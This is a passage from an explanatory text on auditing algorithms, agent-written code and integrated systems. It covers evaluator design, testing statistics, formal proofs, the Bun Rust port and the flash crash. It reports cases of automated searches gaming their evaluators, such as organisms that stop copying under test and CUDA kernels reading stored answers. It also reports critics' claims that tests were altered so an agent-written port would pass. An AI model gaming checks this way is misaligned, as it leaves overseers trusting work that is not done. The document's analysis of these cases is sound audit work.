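The learning rule in Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, is a neural network. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the network produces targets, and a learning agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions towards them. The rule outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games and worked on benchmarks that were not used in the search. Oh and colleagues have published the numbers that define one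 version, so an auditor can run it but can't read any of those numbers as a step in the rule.

An auditor may not be able to simplify a learned rule as people simplified Lion. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that representing learned rules as formulas scales poorly when the rules have many inputs or carry information from one step to the next. The auditor can still test how well the rule trains agents on new tasks, though good results on those tasks may not carry over to others.

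Adrian Thompson's 1996 circuit was even harder to explain. Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had no clock to measure time against. The search ran each candidate on the real chip, so a candidate could benefit from any of that chip's physical properties, including ones that engineers normally design around.

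Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only about a third of them. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet performance fell when he disabled them, possibly because they influenced their neighbours through the chip's electrical properties. The circuit also performed worse on another part of the chip, or at temperatures outside the range it was exposed to during the search.

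Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit's behaviour by measuring its signals. They knew which parts were necessary, but they did not find out how the circuit timed the tones, because the signals they could observe seemed not to change during a pulse.

### The evaluator as a design document

Nobody wrote down why the scheduling rule adds c and m, but someone at Google decided that stranded capacity was the problem and built a simulator to measure it. A designer's specification would normally contain such choices. The evaluator shows what the search rewarded, which data it used and which candidates it rejected outright. It is also more reliable than a document written afterwards, because it determined the result.

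People often work out what they want while writing the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints they had to build into their experiments. An auditor should therefore ask for every version of the evaluator. If the lender's engineer added a penalty for late payroll jobs in the third version, the change suggests that an earlier rule delayed payroll and shows that someone thought this mattered.

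People also express their intentions through inputs other than the evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that the advice in the prompt strongly affected AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, they told it only that a better construction was possible, and it soon found better ones. The starting program and the choice of which parts to leave unchanged can also steer a search. An auditor therefore needs the prompt, the starting program and a record of which parts were left unchanged, as well as the evaluator.

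Unlike a good design document, an evaluator doesn't record why its author chose one measure over another. If it doesn't measure how long urgent jobs wait, the auditor can't tell whether the author forgot about them or knew that another program handled them. Sometimes part of the evaluator isn't readable either. For example, AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity, and the auditor then has only the grading instructions and the grades.

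### High scores for the wrong reason

A search exploits a gap in its evaluator when a candidate earns a high score without doing what the evaluator's author wanted. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a search may try thousands of programs, and if one happens to benefit from a gap, its high score makes it a likely parent for later programs.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of examples from researchers. In one, a search was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program, and the evaluator checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. A candidate passed by returning an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another, the evaluator compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. A candidate deleted the file and produced no output, and the evaluator counted this as a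 match.

A third example shows that a program can pass a test by behaving differently in the test environment than it does elsewhere. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He tested mutants in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster there. The population soon contained organisms that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs and copied quickly everywhere else.

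In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower. The evaluator ran a trusted program to get the right answer, then compared the kernel's answer with it. Some kernels could pass without doing the calculation by reading the right answer from memory that the trusted program had used. Sakana acknowledged the fault and revised its evaluator and its claims.

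Georgiev and colleagues also found what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can only check a finite number of points, so a candidate function can pass while being negative between them. They recommend carefully designed evaluators. That advice applies at least as much to business software, where the author is less likely to have an exact definition of success.

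### Auditing the overnight rule

The auditor of the lender's rule should start with the evaluator, because a fault there could make every later measurement meaningless. She reads it and lists what it measures, what it ignores and which jobs it used. Then she gives it deliberately bad rules, such as one that never runs the largest job and one that crashes halfway through. If either scores well, she has found a gap in the evaluator. She should also write her own short program to measure when the jobs finish, and use it to score the winning rule. A second evaluator that kept each kernel's memory separate from that of the program it was checked against would have exposed Sakana's faulty kernels. These checks can show that a gap exists and whether the winning rule benefits from it, but they can't rule out other gaps.

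The next step is to run the search again, ideally several times. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied part of this process using records of 121 searches. The researchers took 36 points at which a search had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten times for each. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. A rerun is therefore unlikely to reproduce the lender's rule exactly, and a different rule isn't evidence that anyone falsified the record.

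She can learn which features recur across reruns. Suppose that eight out of ten reruns reduce the weight of the same kind of job, with multipliers between 0.2 and 0.6. The reduction probably matters, and 0.37 is one of many multipliers that would work. If the ten rules share no features yet finish the jobs equally early, the lender has no special reason to use the one it has. Features can also recur because of a gap in the evaluator, since every rerun uses the same evaluator.

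Reruns vary greatly in cost. Georgiev and colleagues beat a published result on one simple problem for a few dollars in language model fees, while Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment. *QUBE* (2024) reports that its researchers could not afford to repeat FunSearch's work on a harder mathematical problem as many times as the original team had. The auditor should also ask how many searches the engineer ran before getting this rule. FunSearch's creators did not disclose that number for bin packing, according to *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025).

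If a rerun is too expensive, an auditor with a complete log can still read the edits that led to the best program and see how the score changed with each. There may be only a few to read. In Pelleriti and colleagues' study, the best programs were typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, because most candidates led nowhere.

She can then remove parts of the rule and measure the loss. If the two ratios are removed from Google's scheduling rule, machine B's score becomes −0.9 and machine A's becomes −1.0, so B moves ahead of A despite the cores it would strand. With only the ratios, A, C and D all tie at −2.0. The ratios therefore keep jobs off badly matched machines, and the other terms choose among the well-matched ones. An auditor with the simulator could also measure how much of the 0.7% each pair of terms contributes. She should also try removing parts together,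 because if two parts have the same effect, removing either one alone causes no loss and can mislead her.

Constants need a separate test. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, not their structure, with 24 trials for each program. Tuning matched or beat the search's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. The auditor can do the same with the overnight rule by trying multipliers from 0 to 1. If the jobs finish at almost the same time at any multiplier between 0.2 and 0.6, nobody needs to explain 0.37. If the result gets much worse at 0.36 and 0.38, then 0.37 probably fits a quirk of last year's jobs.

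Once the auditor knows which parts matter, she can try to write a simpler rule that does the same job. Herrmann and Pallez reduced the bin-packing rules to a policy with two thresholds, one for a gap small enough to accept and one for a gap large enough to use later. With the best thresholds for each type of problem, the policy used on average 0.71% fewer bins than the first FunSearch rule and 0.12% fewer than the second. All their experiments ran in minutes on a laptop. They admit that knowing in advance that something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them. If a simpler rule works as well for the lender, it can be adopted, and somebody will understand the rule in use. If every simplification makes the jobs finish later, the original is doing something that the auditor hasn't identified, and she should report that.

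The last step is to test the rule outside the conditions of the search, beginning with jobs from a period that the search did not use. The best of many candidates nearly always looks better than it is. Suppose all 100,000 of the lender's candidates were equally good, and chance shifted each one's measured finishing time independently, with a standard deviation of about a minute. The winner would still appear to finish about 4.4 minutes earlier than the average candidate, but that advantage would disappear on new jobs. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the auditor can't assume it is negligible.

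Pelleriti and colleagues found this problem in programming contests where a search received scores from the public tests but not from the private ones used for judging. Two of the four search systems did worse on the private tests in at least 30% of the scored contests. In one contest, a system's program gained on the public tests while losing 1,610 rating points on the private ones.

New data of the same kind won't show how the rule behaves when conditions change, so the auditor should also try nights with very few jobs, a night when one job is ten times its usual size, and a month-end when urgent jobs arrive late. What she learned by simplifying the rule can help her choose these cases. If the rule works by leaving room for later jobs, for example, it may well fail on a quiet night. Her results will describe only the conditions she tried. But if she finds that the rule starts to do badly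 below 90 jobs, the lender can add a line that switches back to its old rule on nights with fewer than 100.

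## Testing and proving what the system does

The auditor of the lender's overnight rule could test it without knowing why it multiplies by 0.37. She can test any program she can run by giving it an input and deciding whether the output is right. Programmers call a stored input with its expected result a test, and a collection of them a test suite. A proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. Both methods work equally well on code from an engineer, a coding agent or a search, but somebody has to know what the program should do.

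### Where the right answers come from

If a customer pays one day late on 10 December, the late-fee program charges nothing. The auditor can't mark this as a pass or a fail, because nobody at the lender can tell her what the fee should have been.

In differential testing, the auditor gives two programs the same inputs and examines every case where their outputs differ. Suppose the lender still has its previous fee program. She runs both programs on last year's 200,000 payments, and the outputs differ for about 700, all of them December payments that were one day late. She has found the rule without reading any code, but she can't tell from the comparison which program is right. She also can't detect a mistake that both programs share. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far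 more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

She can also let a computer generate inputs at random, but she then needs a way to judge outputs that nobody has worked out in advance. For fees, she might require that two payments with the same balance and lateness incur the same fee in any month. If the generator spreads dates evenly over the year and lateness evenly between 1 and 60 days, about one pair in 390 will break this requirement because of the December rule. A run of 3,000 pairs will almost certainly include at least one such pair. In fuzzing, a common form of random testing, the requirement is often just that the program doesn't crash.

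In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) combined random inputs with differential testing to find bugs in compilers, which translate source code into instructions that a processor can run. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

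### How much a clean result allows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its uses, and the auditor draws n test inputs independently from the same mix as those uses. The chance that she sees no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that would still give her a clean result 5% of the time, she sets

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

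p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of samples of this size would have contained a failure. The same rule gave the 0.6% limit for the reviewer who found nothing wrong in 500 changes.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.001. The program may never fail, but 1,000 failures in a million uses would still be consistent with the tests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, or about 35 days at one test per second. Aviation regulators usually want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years on one machine.

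A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 1,600 per million. If the lender then repairs the fault, the auditor needs a new sample. She can't cross out the failure and report a clean result, because she hasn't tested the repaired program.

The bound also fails if the tests don't resemble actual use. If all 3,000 payments came from March, the auditor has learned nothing about December, when perhaps 4% of payments arrive one day late. If the waiver is a mistake, the program will get 40,000 of every million December payments wrong, forty times the bound. Even a random sample from the whole year would include only about ten payments that the waiver affects. She can draw a separate sample for each situation that matters and report a bound for each. The tests must also be independent, since she may learn little more from 3,000 nearly identical payments than from one.

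### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor expresses the requirement as a quantity that must not exceed zero, such as the failure rate minus 0.001. She then chooses a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. She must supply that evidence herself if she presumes that the program complies, and the company that provides the program must supply it if she presumes that it doesn't.

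The choice of presumption matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose she tests 100 payments and finds no errors. A program that fails once in 100 uses, ten times the limit, would produce this result 37% of the time. She would have no grounds for objecting to the program if she presumed compliance, but would ask for about 3,000 clean tests before accepting it if she presumed non-compliance.

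New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, the law calls for statistically significant audits but doesn't specify which presumption to start from. If auditors presume compliance, employers have an incentive to hand over as little data as possible. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another. Chance could easily produce that difference with 20 applicants in each group, but would almost never produce it with 1,000 in each. Finding no significant difference among 40 people therefore doesn't confirm that the tool treats the groups equally.

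An auditor who checks many requirements also has to allow for false alarms, as she would when comparing a model with many possible parents. She can find faults faster by choosing each input based on earlier outputs, but inputs chosen this way are not a random sample of use, so she should leave them out when she applies the rule of three.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to send a system inputs they choose. They acknowledge that such access can't show what the developers intended, and that an auditor may also need assurance that the system behaves in use as it did in the audit. Testing can't rule out behaviour that somebody has designed to appear only on inputs the tester is unlikely to try.

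### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Bun had many bugs in which it used memory after releasing it, or released it twice, and such bugs can crash a program. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents translated Bun into Rust in May 2026. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models.

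The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, some translating and others reviewing. None of the code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes, then failing tests, while Sumner, the only engineer supervising, read their output and changed their instructions. After 11 days the full suite passed on all six platforms, and he merged just over a million new lines. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year.

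Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same suite could run on both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.39 million individual checks. These tests gave good evidence that the new version behaved like the old one in the situations they covered. But the rule of three doesn't give a valid failure rate here, because developers chose the tests rather than sampling them at random from real use, and the agents kept changing the code until it passed them.

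By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterward, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The Rust version used a type of assertion that the compiler removes from released programs, so the work was removed too. The feature worked in the developers' debugging version but broke for some users, which is a good reason to test the exact version that users receive.

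Another regression occurred because an agent had set a storage limit to a placeholder value of 64, where the original used up to 2,048. That lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. The tests missed the fault, but a careful reader could have found it because a comment beside the number described it as a stand-in.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the test suite had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version, so there was little reason to trust it with a million new lines. Andrew Kelley created Zig and has a stake in the argument, but the 19 regressions support his objection. The tests were better suited to the narrower job of detecting where the translation departed from the original. Sumner was relying more on Rust's compiler than on the suite to prevent the memory errors that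 the tests had missed.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claims that some tests were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which could be true even if somebody edited a few. Some edits are reasonable. One test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and could read the file, so the test failed. An auditor can compare the test files before and after a port and ask for a reason for every changed expectation.

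Early users had good results. The database company Prisma ran a script that had exposed a memory leak in the Zig version. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but never rose above roughly 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this from outside by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

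The first stable Rust release, Bun 1.4.0, came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes for version 1.4.1 listed 202 fixes, at least 15 of them for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early. The notes don't show how many of these regressions came from the port, since 1.4.0 also included months of other changes. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) listed another 166 fixes in October, but many fixes in such lists are for faults older than the port, so the totals don't measure the port's quality.

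Random testing has also continued. Sumner says a fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times, leading to around 15 pull requests. The inputs were designed to reach unusual parts of the code, so the number of runs doesn't indicate how often the parsers fail in ordinary use.

### A C compiler built by sixteen agents

In early 2026, 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. He specified some of the design but spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites he used and could compile the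 Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor.

The kernel was a difficult test because it either started or didn't, and a failure gave no indication of which file was at fault. All 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler that he treated as correct:

1. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and all the others with GCC.
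2. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again, narrowing down the suspects.

Halving the set of suspect files each round would find one bad file among 1,024 in ten rounds. The agents could now work on different bugs at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and Carlini needed another method to find those pairs.

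The compiler still had serious gaps. It used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kB, and Linux's limit was 32 kB. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC with every optimisation off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that did this. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the work is finished.

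Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but thought several design choices were better suited to passing tests than to general use. One of the first complaints on the project's GitHub page was that the compiler could not build "Hello world", a beginner's first program, because it failed to find standard files on the user's computer. Compiling Linux had not tested whether the compiler could find these files on other people's computers.

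### Programs with nothing to compare against

In both projects, correct behavior was unusually well defined from the start. The agents translating Bun had the old version to copy, and Bun imitates Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. According to Bun (2026), version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's tests than Bun 1.3 did. The agents working on the compiler had GCC, existing test suites and a language that was already defined. Success on such projects is weak evidence that agents can build equally reliable software when nobody has built anything like it before.

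The old late-fee program can supply expected results wherever the lender meant to keep the old policy, but not for the holiday fees, which the manager wanted to change. For those, the auditor could ask the lender's compliance staff to work out the fees on 50 December payments by hand, without showing them the program's answers. If the staff disagree with one another, the lender has not yet decided what the program should do, and more testing won't settle it.

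### What a proof adds

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all possible inputs, while testing covers only a sample. Somebody writes the specification in a logical language, and a person or a program constructs a proof that the code satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

A specification for the fee program might require that, for every balance and due date, a payment at least one day late incurs a fee of 5% of the balance, up to $25. Nobody could prove that the current program meets this specification, because it doesn't in December. The failed proof would reveal the December rule even if nobody had thought to test a December date. When there are few possible inputs, testing them all is as conclusive as a proof. For example, a sorting routine can receive five numbers in only 541 different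 orders, counting ties.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it took great skill. The checker will therefore reject an invalid proof whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search. The auditor has to trust the checker, but it can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, and it can then check proofs about thousands of programs.

Rust's compiler offers a limited version of this. It accepts ordinary Rust code only if it can establish that the code is free of certain memory errors, whoever wrote it. Programmers can mark a passage as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, and Sumner reports that about 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside such passages. The compiler also has no information about Bun's purpose, so it couldn't flag a storage limit of 64.

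Full proofs can eliminate faults that testing keeps finding in other software. Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts have a formal proof of correctness. They found some errors in the parts that the proof did not cover. But in about six years of processor time, they found no case where the version under development in early 2011 compiled a program wrongly. CompCert was the only compiler they tested that achieved this.

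Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so researchers have been testing whether language models can do it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof for each. They used three systems: Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust; and Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs.

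| System | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The tasks differed between systems, so the rates are not directly comparable. Dafny and Verus also pass much of the work to an automatic solver, whereas more of a Lean proof usually has to be written out. An auditor of a Dafny or Verus proof therefore has to trust the solver and the translation into its language, which together are much larger than Lean's core checker.

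Models did far worse when they also had to write the specification. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set 161 such problems in Lean, and the models it tested completely solved at most one. These results come from models available in 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Bursuc and colleagues found that success had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year on an older set of Dafny tasks, which supplied the program and required only help with the proof.

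A low success rate makes proving slower but doesn't make the successful proofs less reliable, because the checker rejects the failures. The auditor does need to look for shortcuts. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus let an author assume a statement without proving it. These shortcuts are useful in unfinished work, and a simple search will find them.

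### Proving the wrong thing

A valid proof can be useless if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept the easy proof. The same gap let an empty list pass when an automated search was supposed to repair a sorting program.

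Adding requirements one at a time shows how hard it can be to close such a gap. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3:

| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that meets them |
|---|---|
| In order | (empty list) |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, no values added or lost | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, each value appears as often as in the input | None |

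The third specification looks complete, and a reviewer could easily approve it. It fails only when the input contains a repeated number.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems for coordinating several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to their surroundings, not in the protocols that the proofs covered.

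Researchers have developed several ways to check a specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests specifications with examples. A specification must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so the output 1, 1, 3 would reveal the flaw in the third specification above. About half of the specifications written by the best model passed. *CLEVER* is stricter and requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to one that a person wrote and the model has not seen. A company seldom has a correct specification to compare with, but it could ask two people to write specifications separately and investigate any differences.

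The auditor can also test the specification by breaking the program on purpose. If she changes the lender's fee from 5% to zero and the program still passes verification, the specification is too weak. She should check the specification for contradictions too. If it applies only to balances that are both above and below $100, no balance can meet the condition, so any program will satisfy the specification.

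None of these checks can determine what the lender wants. A coding agent that writes the specification by reading its own code may include the December waiver as a requirement, and the proof will then succeed. But the specification should at least be much shorter than the four hundred lines it describes, and it would state the waiver explicitly. The auditor can show the manager that line and ask whether it belongs there.

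## Checking how the components work together

Suppose the lender corrects its specification, and the fee program and the overnight rule both pass the auditor's tests. One of the overnight jobs records the day's payments, and another runs the fee program. If the rule puts the fee job first, the lender will charge late fees to customers who paid on time. Testing the program and the rule separately would not reveal this problem, because the program applies its specification correctly to the records it has, and the rule finishes the jobs early, which is all that its evaluator measures.

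### Four faults between components

Davis and colleagues list four common faults of integration, which they take from a 2020 case study of aerospace development. All four could occur at the lender:

- Poor sequencing means that components act in the wrong order, as when the fee job runs before the payments job.
- Inadequate safety margins can result when someone adds or removes a component. Say the overnight jobs finish at 5 a.m. and the branches open at 6. Two suppliers each promise to delay the jobs by no more than 40 minutes. Either delay fits into the spare hour, but the two together take 80 minutes.
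- Missing warnings leave people unaware of a failure. The model that reads customers' letters might return an empty reply when it can't read a scan, and the fee program might treat an empty reply as "no waiver requested". The customer then pays the fee, and nobody at the lender learns that the letter went unread.
- Unanticipated outputs come from inputs that nobody expected. A website might publish a letter that reliably gets a fee waived, and thousands of customers might copy it. The model recognises every request and the program waives every fee, as designed, but the lender never meant to stop charging late fees.

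The last two examples involve people as well as software, as did the 737 MAX crashes, to which a gap in pilot training contributed. An auditor who examines only the software will miss faults of this kind.

### What the review found

Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases in November 2024 to learn how audits of AI deal with integration. They searched for documents that mentioned auditing and AI close together. With 77 more from their own collection, they had 4,259 documents to screen, and they kept the 58 that covered connections beyond the model.

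They sorted these connections into three types. Inter-component integration connects parts of one AI system, such as its data and its model. System-environment integration connects an AI system with the people and organisations around it. Multi-system integration connects two or more AI systems, typically a general-purpose model from one company and an application that another company built on it.

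They also identified four functions that the audits serve:

- In risk exploration, auditors look for connections that might fail, often by putting a set of questions to developers and users.
- In risk determination, they measure whether a suspected fault occurs and how serious it is, and may give a pass or a fail.
- Coordination settles who examines what, who must supply information, and what the audit leaves out.
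- Procedural regularity means recording the steps consistently, so that other people can repeat the audit or compare it with a standard.

About 65.5% of the 58 documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The documents named 33 qualities to assess, most often technical performance, which 69% included. Only three qualities were specific to integration. Six documents (10.3%) assessed compatibility, meaning whether the connecting parts work together, for instance whether their software versions match. Five (8.6%) assessed completeness, meaning whether a process has all the parts it needs. Four (6.9%) assessed oversight, meaning whether somebody clearly has the authority to decide.

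Every document had to cover more than the model to be included, but some reported few measurements of anything else. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of skin cancer classifiers that reported only measures of the model, such as the share of cancers it detected. Audits involving general-purpose models usually examined the supplier's and customer's risks separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving an outside supplier. An auditor of the lender's rented model would therefore find few examples to follow.

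The review's search ended before coding agents came into wide use, and it relied on academic databases, which don't contain the audits that companies keep private. It would also have missed work by engineers who test connections thoroughly but don't call it an audit. The researchers included only documents in English and left out the texts of technical standards. They recorded what each audit set out to assess, without judging whether it succeeded. Their percentages therefore describe a young research literature and can't be used to estimate how many AI systems in use have had their connections checked.

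### An audit of three connections in a hospital

Davis and colleagues illustrate each of the three sites with a hospital example. A single audit could cover all three, and invented figures show what the auditor would measure.

One example is a connection that sends patients' records to a diagnostic model. The auditor picks 3,000 records at random and compares each field with what the model received. Suppose one laboratory reports blood glucose in millimoles per litre, but the model reads every value as milligrams per decilitre. A normal result of 5.5 millimoles per litre equals 99 milligrams per decilitre, so the model would treat a healthy patient's glucose as dangerously low. The laboratory's figure is correct, and the model would have handled 99 correctly.

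She then runs the model on both versions of every altered record. If 60 of the 3,000 records arrived altered and the diagnosis changed for nine of them, the connection corrupted 2% of the records and changed 0.3% of the diagnoses. She should also send a few records with missing fields to see whether anyone receives a warning.

At the system-environment site, she studies how doctors use the system's advice when they decide which patients need urgent care. The accuracy of the advice isn't enough, because doctors can follow bad advice or reject good advice. She needs cases whose right answer is known from what later happened to the patient. Suppose the advice is right for 900 of 1,000 patients:

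| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (900) | 855 right decisions | 45 wrong decisions |
| Advice is wrong (100) | 60 wrong decisions | 40 right decisions |

The doctors make 895 right decisions with the system's help, slightly fewer than the 900 the system would have got right alone. To find out whether it helps them, the auditor has to measure how they do without it. If they would have made 880 right decisions on similar patients, the system helps, but by less than its own accuracy suggests. The auditor should look most closely at the 60 bad recommendations that doctors followed. She can ask whether the doctors had the time to check the advice and the authority to overrule it.

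In the multi-system example, a commercial language model summarises each patient's record, and a second AI model uses the summary to calculate a risk score that guides treatment. For 500 patients, the auditor has clinicians extract the relevant facts from the full record. She calculates one score from those facts and another from the summary, then counts how many patients cross the treatment threshold with one score but not the other.

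An average could hide the problem. Suppose the summaries omit an important fact for 25 of the 500 patients, or 5%, which the supplier might consider a good result. If 20 of those 25 are among the 50 sickest patients, whose records are the longest, the summaries omit an important fact for 40% of the people who most need an accurate score. The makers of the risk model wouldn't have found this by testing it on full records. The hospital can keep the 500 cases and repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the language model, as long as the supplier announces the change.

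### Reconstructing the flash crash

An audit done in advance can test only the connections that somebody thought of. After a failure, investigators can work backwards from the records, as US regulators did after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered much of the loss.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together, and their staffs published a preliminary report after twelve days, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), took almost five months.

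The investigators began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that some 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., so the investigators narrowed their search to the ten largest holders on each side of the market. One firm stood out because it sold E-minis but bought none between 2:32 and 2:51.

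Trading records for the E-mini showed the time of each trade to the second, the order of trades within each second, the accounts involved, and which party had accepted the other's standing offer. Investigators could therefore follow the contracts from one account to the next.

The firm was selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that was set to make up 9% of all trading, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of these contracts, then began to sell them and traded them rapidly among themselves. If that raised trading to 30,000 contracts a minute, the program would try to sell 2,700, even though there were no new buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

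No program had to malfunction for prices to fall. The selling program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders followed much the same pattern as on the previous three days. Other traders, who profit from price differences between markets, then spread the fall from futures to shares. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his response to the report, that there was "no one culprit". The E-mini began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped all trading in it for five seconds. The safeguard did not depend on finding a fault in anyone's program.

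The reconstruction changed people's minds about where the crash began. Many had blamed high-frequency traders, but Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, notes that the regulators traced it to an asset manager's simple selling program. However, the blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) complained of "impressive graphs, but few convincing answers".

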